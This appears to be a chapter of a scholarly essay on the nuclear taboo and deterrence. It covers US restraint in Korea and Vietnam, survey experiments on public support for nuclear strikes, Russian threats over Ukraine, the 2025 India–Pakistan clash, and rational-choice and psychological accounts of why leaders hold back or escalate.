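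### Korea

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb less than a year before and had little ability to threaten the United States with one. American and South Korean troops retreated to a small area around the port of Pusan. They recovered, but in late November Chinese armies entered the war in force and drove them back again. President Harry Truman had used the bomb five years earlier, and it was now central to American defence plans.

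The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave mainly military reasons against using the atomic bomb in the Korean War. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia when Europe mattered more, and they saw few good targets in Korea. They also worried that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

Using the bomb also raised strong political objections. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that even if atomic and ordinary bombs achieved the same results, the world would react very differently, because it saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month Truman accidentally gave reporters the impression that he was actively considering using the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to argue against it.

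Tannenwald doubts that the military objections were independent of the moral and political ones. Officials who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to see good targets in Korea than those who opposed it. She also attributes the army's lack of preparation for battlefield atomic warfare partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. This is plausible, but an American exercise in the autumn of 1951 confirmed how hard it was to find large bodies of enemy troops in time to bomb them, and that difficulty did not depend on anyone's moral views.

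Truman seems to have been horrified by the bomb after Hiroshima. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But he did not rule out using it again. In April 1951 his government gave General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, authority to retaliate with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, wanted the government to treat nuclear weapons as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". His National Security Council discussed using them on seven occasions that spring. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, but admitted in March that world opinion at the time prevented the United States from using the bomb. These discussions were private, so the two men's remarks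 were not meant to intimidate the enemy.

In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China in case the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the restraint on both gas and nuclear weapons. It was due to take effect the following year, but the Chinese agreed to acceptable terms within weeks. Historians still dispute whether American nuclear threats influenced that decision.

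Tannenwald concludes that the emerging taboo prevented a casual resort to nuclear weapons, which allowed time for the war to end in other ways. The records support that modest claim. They also show that the president and secretary of state thought breaking the taboo would do political damage, and were preparing to accept that damage.

### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly with less loss of life than the actual war. He recalled very little fear that the Soviet Union or China would respond with nuclear weapons.

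Officials feared that China would join the war if the United States used nuclear weapons or invaded North Vietnam, though the Joint Chiefs thought this risk smaller than the civilians did. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, warned Johnson in February 1965 that using nuclear weapons against the Chinese would probably draw in the Soviet Union. He added that it would lead to accusations that the United States used such weapons only on non-white people.

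Several senior officials also rejected the weapons on principle. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on the threat to do so. He said this years later and had reason to present himself well, but documents from the time also suggest that officials opposed using the weapons. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the Vietnam War. He marked the last, using small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam, "virtually unthinkable".

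Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. He tried to interest the government in small nuclear weapons for Vietnam. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical devices in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles or conventional munitions, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects or location. He was a frustrated advocate of these weapons, but his story is among the best evidence that officials were responding to something other than the damage.

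In a secret study for the Pentagon in 1966–67, Freeman Dyson and three other scientists gave a more practical reason not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They expected little military advantage because enemy troops were dispersed and hidden by forest. American bases and ports would be much better targets if the other side ever obtained nuclear weapons and retaliated.

In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops surrounded a garrison of American marines at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington closed it down because they feared a leak. Rumours spread anyway, and the public outcry was so strong that the White House denied ever considering the use of nuclear weapons.

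President Richard Nixon had few personal inhibitions about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a huge attack on North Vietnam. It included possible nuclear strikes on the main passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the enemy's supply route, and an even more secret study examined using nuclear weapons on the railway lines to China. Nixon cancelled the operation after massive protests against the war that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, which is hard to reconcile with this planning.

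Nixon wrote that he had rejected the nuclear option because the uproar at home and abroad would have damaged American foreign policy on all fronts. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have held back if he could have used the weapons in secret. If she is right, Nixon held back because other people would have been horrified, though he did not share their horror. Restraint of this kind depends on voters and allies who would object, and can work even when the leader has no conscience.

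By the Gulf War of 1991, senior officials were defending the taboo themselves. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoirs telling the secretary of defense, "Let's not even think about nukes." He had his staff study the option anyway, and found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to do serious damage to one armoured division dispersed in the desert. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." But the United States was winning easily, so these officials gave up little by taking this position.

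### A line with no halfway point

Thomas Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), distinguishes non-use between the superpowers from non-use against countries without nuclear weapons. The prospect of retaliation made starting a nuclear war look unwise to both superpowers except in the worst emergency, which never came. In every other case he discussed, the possible target had no nuclear weapons, so he looked for a reason other than retaliation.

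Schelling found part of his explanation in a speech that Lyndon Johnson gave in September 1964. Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling took this to mean that the years of restraint were an investment that a leader who used the weapon would throw away. In the model, N grows every year that nobody uses a nuclear weapon.

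Destructive power does not fully explain why people treat nuclear weapons as different. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling thought that many people felt everything nuclear was different and saw no need to argue about it. Others argued, much as he had about gas, that "none" is a clear limit in a way that "only small ones" is not. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon championed by Cohen that kills mainly by radiation, made this argument in the 1960s and again in the 1970s. They feared that leaders would be tempted to use it, which would open the way to using larger nuclear weapons.

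Schelling's best evidence that Soviet leaders accepted the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is their military spending. Throughout the 1960s, Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it bought expensive aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. These would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. Schelling's other Soviet example, the war in Afghanistan, is weaker because guerrillas scattered through mountains made poor nuclear targets and Moscow could survive losing that war.

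He did not know whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if someone had broken it. If Truman had used the bomb against the Chinese in Korea, people might have been even more horrified than they were after Hiroshima. They might also have decided that nuclear weapons were effective and even saved lives, especially if the bombs had hit only soldiers.

### Asking the public

Dulles and Nixon both assumed that using nuclear weapons would revolt the public. In the past fifteen years, political scientists have tested that assumption by showing people invented news stories and asking what the government should do.

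Press, Sagan and Valentino reported one of the first of these experiments in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers gave each group a different estimate of how likely the conventional attack was to work.

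Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) then used a harsher scenario, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In it, the United States is winning a ground war against Iran but expects to lose another 20,000 troops. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war quickly and kill 100,000 civilians, or 2 million in another version.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave the same story to 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. They varied the number of soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000, and one version mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war. In all but one variant, the nuclear strike prevented any further American losses.

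| Study | The choice | Chose the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Aversion* | Conventional and nuclear attacks both 90% likely to work | 19% |
| | Conventional attack only 70% likely to work | 39% |
| | Conventional attack only 45% likely to work | 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Kill 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 troops | 56% |
| | Kill 2 million civilians to save 20,000 troops | 48% |
| Slovic and colleagues | Kill 100,000 civilians, troop losses not mentioned | 14% |
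| | Kill 100,000 civilians to save 40,000 troops | 50% |
| | Kill 2 million civilians, troop losses not mentioned | 15% |
| | Kill 2 million civilians to save 40,000 troops | 36% |

Most people in these experiments did not treat nuclear use as unthinkable. They were more willing to choose it when it worked better or saved more of their own soldiers, though they did have some aversion to it. When Sagan and Valentino offered a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, about 67 percent chose it, compared with 56 percent for the nuclear strike.

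In the 2024 study, people supported a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranians about as often as one that killed 100,000, until American losses reached 8,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to "psychic numbing", a tendency to feel little more about a very large number of deaths than about a smaller one. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save only 100 soldiers. Some respondents compared the deaths as ratios, and one wrote that "100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok".

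Attitudes to punishment predicted the answers well. People who held at least five of the eight views measured, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to choose the nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Differences in these attitudes accounted for most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Women chose the strike more often than men whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less often when it did not.

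NSC-68, a major American policy paper of 1950, predicted that more people in Western Europe than in the United States would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Schwartz (2024) quotes this prediction in an article for the website Lawfare and describes his own experiments in the United States and India. Participants were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used a nuclear weapon than when their own government did, and between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use by foreign countries. None of the target countries in his hypothetical scenarios had nuclear weapons.

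A 2025 study by Sagan and Valentino gives more reason for hope. They showed people arguments for and against nuclear use together, as in a real debate. CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs, reports in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that most arguments had little effect once people had read the reply. The exception was a warning that American use would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect. Schelling's tradition of non-use therefore seems easier to defend to voters on grounds of self-interest than on ethical grounds.

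### What the surveys can tell us about leaders

Survey respondents are not bound by their answers, and Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. The Iran scenarios also make the benefit unusually certain, because respondents read that the strike would end the war. A real president would hear doubts about that and about how Russia, China and America's allies would respond. The 2024 study used paid volunteers from an online panel, split evenly between men and women and almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so its percentages are not estimates for the whole country.

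There is less evidence about people with experience of government. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. The games seem a better guide to how leaders behave than an online survey, but the players, like survey respondents, faced no real consequences, and current officials may think differently.

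The surveys help show how much support a president might lose at home by ordering a nuclear strike. Nixon expected an uproar, but these results suggest that a later president who promised to save American lives might face a smaller one. People can also change their minds in either direction once they see pictures of the victims. Gallup found overwhelming approval of the atomic bombings in August 1945, but according to Tannenwald, Americans had turned against first use by 1954.

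None of this disproves a taboo among officials, whom Tannenwald mainly studied. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, call the survey evidence "impressive, if contested". They complain that researchers sort every motive into calculation or norms and so miss important differences within each. For example, a leader who holds back because too many civilians would die may change course if accurate low-yield weapons are expected to kill fewer of them, while a leader who rejects everything nuclear will not.

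### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested nuclear restraint towards a country without nuclear weapons more severely than any war since Vietnam. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he threatened anyone who interfered with consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces onto higher alert.

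Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, argues that the reaction put Russia on the defensive. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their published doctrine, which allowed nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack or when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. Russia could hardly claim that its existence was threatened by a war it could end by withdrawing.

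The most dangerous period came that autumn. As Russia's army retreated, Putin announced the annexation of the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to defend them by all available means. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) reports that American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that he would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The estimate was an outside judgment about a hypothetical situation and was not evidence of a Russian order or plan.

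The leaders of China and India spoke publicly against nuclear use that autumn, and in November the G20 summit in Bali, which Russia attended, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The evidence does not fully support Podvig's conclusion that nuclear weapons proved essentially unusable. As he says himself, nobody knows for certain whether Russia was considering their use. Ukrainian troops never came close to retaking Crimea, so the condition in the American estimate was never met. The United States had also warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences", and fear of the American response could have restrained Putin as much as international disapproval did.

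The pushback clearly gave Russia more to lose by making nuclear threats. Russia depended more on China and India for trade after Western sanctions, so their objections mattered. Sergey Karaganov, a Russian commentator who has called for a nuclear strike on a NATO country, conceded in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the non-Western world. But since November 2024, Russia's policy has allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. This is a lower threshold than the previous one, a threat to the survival of the state.

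Nuclear threats have continued. At the end of September 2026, Russia sent NATO an informal diplomatic note about Kaliningrad, its Baltic territory between Poland and Lithuania. In it, Russia said it was ready to use its whole arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", if NATO countries tried to cut Kaliningrad off from the rest of Russia. LADbible's *Putin threatens to nuke NATO for the first time* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, attributes the threat to Putin in its headline, although Russia made it in the note. NATO replied that its activities posed no risk to Russia. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not take the threat seriously, but a senior European defence official told Reuters that it was serious.

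The Kaliningrad note resembles ordinary Cold War deterrence because it is a conditional threat against an alliance with three nuclear powers. A November article by Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, is harder to classify. Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026), citing the Russian news agency TASS, reports his claim that Ukraine and Western countries had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. He also said that the president always weighs whether a response would be proportionate to the damage. Medvedev has made nuclear threats throughout the war, and he gave no evidence of an actual plan. If his description is accurate, Russian leaders do discuss breaking the taboo and decide by calculation.

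### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other directly. India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Bunn describes the fighting that followed as the first large-scale aerial combat, missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any such meeting was planned. The announcement may have been a signal to India and the United States, which was pressing both sides to stop. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that day.

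Waltz's theory explains the end of this crisis better than its beginning. Both governments could destroy each other's cities, and both stopped after four days, but their nuclear weapons had not prevented the fighting. Strategists have long suspected that such weapons can make smaller clashes more likely, because each side trusts the other not to escalate too far.

The nuclear taboo offers less reassurance in South Asia. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an Indian disarmament group's summary of Tannenwald's work, reports that she finds the taboo weakening in India and weak in Pakistan. India has a no-first-use policy but appears to be drifting away from it. Many Pakistanis see nuclear weapons as their ultimate defence against a much stronger neighbour. If Indian troops broke through into Pakistan, fear of Indian retaliation would have to restrain Pakistani leaders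 who already faced defeat.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and one of its most important nuclear sites, Pickaxe Mountain, may lie 100 metres under granite, where even the largest American conventional bombs might not destroy it. The choice between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site is much like the one in the 2013 experiment, in which support for a nuclear strike rose as the conventional attack became less likely to work.

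President Donald Trump said in an interview on 15 October that he would not use a nuclear weapon in Iran: "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Reuters, *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). He also said the United States might have to attack Pickaxe Mountain, but did not say it would use nuclear weapons to do so.

On 1 November the commentator Tucker Carlson claimed that the administration might be within days of launching a nuclear strike on Iran. He gave no evidence, and the White House said he had no insight into military planning or the president's thinking. The claim prompted public discussion of how such a strike might work. In *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?*, Altman (2026) called the idea absurd in his headline but still discussed it. No public evidence shows that the government had such a plan.

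Experts interviewed for *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) thought such a strike was very unlikely and would badly damage American interests. It would probably not destroy Iran's whole nuclear programme or its stock of enriched uranium. Pauly, the scholar of war games, expected it to push other countries to build nuclear weapons and called the idea "catastrophically stupid". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it would make nuclear use by others more likely. These are mostly arguments about consequences, the kind Sagan and Valentino found most persuasive with the public.

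Trump's stated reason for refusing to use nuclear weapons was that they were unnecessary. He did not call them wrong, as McNamara had, or say that Americans don't do such things, as Sununu had. That kind of refusal holds only while the president believes conventional weapons are enough, and they may not be enough against Pickaxe Mountain.

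## Do wartime leaders weigh costs the way the theory assumes?

Restraint based on calculation can fail in two ways. A leader may calculate correctly and find that using the weapon is the better choice. Or a leader may be too frightened, angry or mistaken to weigh gains and losses as the inequality G − N > qL describes. A better threat or offer can change the mind of a leader who calculates, but it may have no effect on one who does not.

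### Why rational enemies miss a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each $20. Each can expect $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops governments from agreeing on such a split. His question also applies to weapons. When restraint ends, a bargain has failed in the same way, because two enemies who both have gas are usually better off if neither uses it.

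One of his answers is that leaders know things their enemies do not, and have reasons to hide or lie about them. If both sides in the example are sure of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know. But weak states gain by pretending to be strong, so their enemies discount even honest warnings from strong ones. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

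A strong state may also have to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it expected to win would have spoiled the plan. Germany had the same problem with its nerve agents. It would have had to reveal tabun to deter the Allies with it, and they could then have copied it and worked on protection. Because Germany kept it secret, Churchill's planners probably weighed a gas war in July 1944 without knowing what Germany could have used in retaliation.

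A warning is easier to believe if it comes with a step that a bluffer would not take, such as mobilising troops. But such steps can bring war closer. According to Fearon, a rational government may accept a real risk of war to prove that it is serious.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepted that this kind of uncertainty is necessary for war but denied that it is sufficient. On his account, explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, even a good theory of rational leaders can show only when restraint is more likely to fail, not whether it will fail in a given crisis.

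### Fear of being struck first

Even enemies who understand each other perfectly may be unable to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot.

Suppose two sides are fighting over a stake worth 100, war costs each of them 15, and whoever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each side then expects 55 from attacking first. Peace would have to give each of them at least 55, or 110 in total, so no division of the stake can satisfy both. If attacking first wins only 60 percent of the time, each side needs 45, and any split between 45 and 55 will hold. A stable split always exists when the two sides' costs add up to more than the whole stake, as they would in most nuclear wars. The danger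 is a first strike successful enough to spare the attacker most of those costs.

Fearon doubted that an advantage of this size has caused many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever they agreed. He thought it more likely that the advantage leaves less room for a deal, which makes other disputes harder to settle. He was also sceptical of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which neither side wants to strike unless the other is about to, because enemies in that position should be able to reassure each other by talking. He noted that the theorist Robert Powell had denied that such a spiral could happen between rational adversaries. But reassurance is harder in the middle of a war, when each side expects the other to lie.

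A state that is losing ground to a rival has a different reason to strike early. Suppose states A and B will share something worth 100 a year for ten years, and each would lose 100 by fighting a war. B has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 percent chance from next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of 1,000, less 100, which is 600. If it waits, the most A can give it this year is 100. After that, A can push B down to what B could expect from a war, which is 30 percent of the remaining 900, less 100, or 170. Waiting is therefore worth at most 270 to B, so B attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35, which gives B 650 and A 350, compared with the 200 that A can expect from war. But nobody can make A keep to that split once A is stronger.

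This kind of reasoning comes up when a rival is about to acquire nuclear weapons. In August 1969, after fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border, a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Soviet Union did not attack. Bunn lists six motives for using nuclear weapons first: prevention, pre-empting an attack, saving the state or regime, securing a major victory, coercing an enemy, and firing weapons before the enemy can destroy them. He says governments have planned or considered actions for each reason.

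### Castro's letter

On the night of 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro went to the Soviet embassy in Havana and dictated a letter to Nikita Khrushchev. He expected an American attack within one to three days, most likely by air, and said Cubans would resist whatever happened. But if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to strike first with nuclear weapons. He said that would be the moment to remove the danger for good, however terrible the solution.

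Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a Soviet nuclear first strike. By the time he replied, on 30 October, he had already agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. He told Castro that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro answered the next day that he had not meant an unprovoked attack, but that the Soviet Union should not hesitate once an invasion had begun.

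Much of the letter follows from Castro's beliefs, although it is easy to read as madness. He took an invasion to mean that nuclear war was coming anyway, and in that case the side that fired first would suffer less. In the model's terms, he thought restraint would not save Cuba from L, so the prospect of L gave him no reason to wait. The weak point was his belief that an invasion meant nuclear war. Kennedy's advisers were planning a conventional invasion and did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons.

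Castro also seems to have put a high value on things other than his people's survival. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, recalled asking him at a 1992 conference in Havana what would have happened to Cuba if the Soviet Union had followed his advice. By McNamara's account, Castro said that Cuba would have been totally destroyed, and that he had recommended using the weapons anyway. A threat to destroy Cuba could not have deterred a leader who had already accepted its destruction. But the decision belonged to Khrushchev, who had not accepted the destruction of his own country of more than 200 million people.

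### Gambling for resurrection

A leader may also have little to lose because other people will bear the losses. Economists use the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for the owners of a failing bank, too, when they make long-shot bets with their depositors' money. They keep the bank if a bet succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails.

Suppose a ruler is losing a war and has a 2 percent chance of surviving defeat. If he uses a mass-casualty weapon, his chance rises to 5 percent, but the enemy is certain to retaliate against his cities. Suppose also that he values his own survival at 1,000 units and the retaliation does 1,000 units of harm to his country. The extra 3 percentage points are worth 30 units to him, so he will use the weapon unless he cares at least 3 percent as much about his country's ruin as about his own life. This would be terrible for the country, but he would be a rational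 actor by the usual definition. Making the threatened retaliation ten times worse would deter him only if he cared at least 0.3 percent as much, and it would not deter a ruler who did not care at all.

Fearon thought that leaders who enjoy the benefits of war without bearing its costs were very important in practice, but he set such cases aside to see how war could occur between states that act as single, rational units.

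The example suggests two ways to restrain such a ruler. One is to threaten him personally. If his enemies convince him that they will hunt down whoever orders the attack, so that his chance of surviving after using the weapon falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, he does better by holding back. The other is to offer him a way out. If he can go into exile with a 40 percent chance of living safely, the weapon would have to give him better odds than that to be worth using. Saddam Hussein had a way out in 1991, but Hitler had none in 1945.

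An offer of this kind works only if the ruler trusts it. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in 2003 and went into exile in Nigeria. Less than three years later he was under arrest, and an international court eventually sentenced him to fifty years in prison. This served justice but gave other rulers a reason to distrust offers of exile. Powell (2006) argued more generally that disputes over things nobody can divide, which might include a ruler's hold on power, are problems of commitment, in which a deal may well exist but one side cannot rely on the other to honour it.

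The gamble also depends on the weapon improving the ruler's chances, which nerve gas would probably not have done for Hitler in April 1945.

### Errors about the enemy

The leaders described so far may be cruel or badly informed, but they reason consistently from what they believe. Many psychologists and political scientists doubt that leaders in a crisis reason this consistently.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders usually think their own intentions are obvious, especially when they have no plans to expand, and so seldom ask how their actions look to the other side. In the autumn of 1950, American officials thought China could see that they meant it no harm, even as their troops advanced towards its border. China attacked those troops. The effect of a threat or a reassurance depends on how the enemy understands it.

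Leaders also misjudge power, sometimes wildly. In May 1967, a few weeks before Israel defeated Egypt in six days, the Egyptian minister of war estimated that his forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel. Lebow and Stein (1989) cite this estimate in *Rational Deterrence Theory* and ask how the theory should treat it. The theory can set the estimate aside if it is a rare case of disordered thinking, but will often give the wrong answer if leaders make such mistakes regularly.

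### Losing makes people take risks

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. In one of their experiments, people chose between winning 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of winning 4,000. Eighty percent took the sure 3,000, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the gains were changed to losses, 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble lost more on average.

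Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and that people are willing to take bad gambles to avoid a certain loss. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* replaces the usual assumption of rationality with these findings and reworks three standard models of deterrence.

This affects restraint in two opposite ways. A leader who is content with things as they are should be easier to deter than the simple model predicts. In the base example, he holds back once the chance of retaliation is above 0.25. If he feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the possible loss of 100 counts as 200, and he holds back once the chance is above 0.125. But a leader who is already losing should be harder to deter, because doing nothing means a certain loss and the weapon offers a chance of escaping it. He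 might use gas or a nuclear weapon even when he expects it to leave him worse off on average.

Wartime leaders who consider these weapons are often losing or fear they soon will be. Lebow and Stein found that leaders who challenge deterrence to make gains are relatively uncommon. They cite studies suggesting that fear of loss largely drove Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. In the laboratory experiments, people chose between modest, mostly imaginary sums and were told the exact odds. Leaders at war don't know the exact odds, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

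### Revenge

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, think people believe threats of nuclear retaliation because everyone knows what it is to want revenge, even though a rational leader would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. They argue that humans evolved this desire because it frightened off attackers, but that people seeking revenge aren't thinking about future attackers. People seeking revenge expect to enjoy hitting back, which distorts how they weigh costs and benefits. The researchers distinguish revenge from tit-for-tat retaliation, which can be cold, measured and proportionate.

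On this view, troops stationed in an ally's territory deter attacks because their deaths would make their home country angry enough to fight. A promise to punish something that does not threaten a country's identity or welfare is much less convincing, and the article gives Obama's red line in Syria as an example. Rage is also difficult to fake. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, that he wanted North Vietnam to think he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris begging for peace within two days, but the plan does not appear to have worked.

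The desire for revenge helps deter a first attack, but it also weakens a leader's restraint once his country has been hit. A leader whose cities are burning may count the enemy's suffering as a gain. If this adds 20 to the benefit of using the weapon in the base example, the net gain becomes 45, and he holds back only if the chance of retaliation exceeds 0.45. Hitler's V-weapon attacks were partly revenge of this kind.

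No country has had to decide whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so this theory of why second strikes are credible rests on evidence about individuals and on comparisons with chimpanzees and bonobos. Governments have staffs and procedures that slow an angry leader down. Churchill was furious about the flying bombs in July 1944, but he asked for a calculation and accepted its result three weeks later. An American president deciding whether to retaliate after a missile attack, however, might have only minutes.

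### When a taboo meets another duty

Finding a weapon unthinkable may not protect a leader from these pressures, because psychologists have found that this kind of refusal depends on the alternative. People are often outraged when asked to trade a sacred value, such as a human life, for money. When they have to choose between two sacred values, such as one life and another, they find the choice painful but still make it.

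Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, applies this to weapons, arguing that a taboo can stop restraining a leader when it conflicts with another strong norm. A general may consider it wrong to use gas and also wrong to let his own soldiers die when he could save them. Once he sees the decision this way, he can justify using gas to himself as a tragic choice.

One of Dolan's examples is General George Marshall, who wanted to use gas against Japanese troops in 1945. Judging by his remarks to Stimson, Marshall may never have felt the taboo very strongly. But Dolan's argument fits the surveys about a nuclear strike on Iran, in which support rose with the number of American soldiers the strike would save. The argument also implies that a taboo is weakest in a long and bloody war, when a leader is most tempted to use the weapon.

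### Hitler's demolition order

On 19 March 1945, after Allied armies had crossed the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything of value inside Germany that the enemy could use. The order's stated purpose was to slow the enemy's advance, and armies had often destroyed what they could not hold. But Speer reported that Hitler had shown contempt for the German people the day before, which suggests a motive closer to revenge on his own country.

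Either motive can be described as rational. A leader whose only goal was to fight for as long as possible might reasonably destroy the territory he retreated from, although destroying bridges and supplies also hurt his own troops. A leader who thought the nation had failed him and deserved to perish would be acting consistently with that belief by destroying it. The motive hardly matters for deterrence, because a threat to destroy German industry could not restrain a man who had just ordered its destruction.

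The order mostly failed because the people who had to carry it out did not want to. Speer travelled the country persuading generals, regional party leaders and factory managers to delay. On 30 March he got Hitler to sign a further decree that put his own ministry in charge of carrying out the demolitions and allowed it to disable plants instead of destroying them. Speer emphasized these efforts at Nuremberg, but historians have since concluded that he exaggerated his role. Many managers, workers, mayors and officers had their own reasons to save the places where they expected to live and work after the war, and they were weighing costs much as the theory assumes, even if Hitler was not.

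### The quarrel over the evidence

In the 1980s, political scientists argued about whether cases like these disprove deterrence theory. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had studied crises in detail and found that threats frequently failed. They concluded that the theory assumes leaders who are rational, eager to take risks for gain, free from domestic pressure, and clear about which side is the attacker. Most real leaders did not fit this description, and some calculated as the theory expected but acted otherwise. Lebow and Stein dismissed theories of rational deterrence as "poorly specified theories about nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

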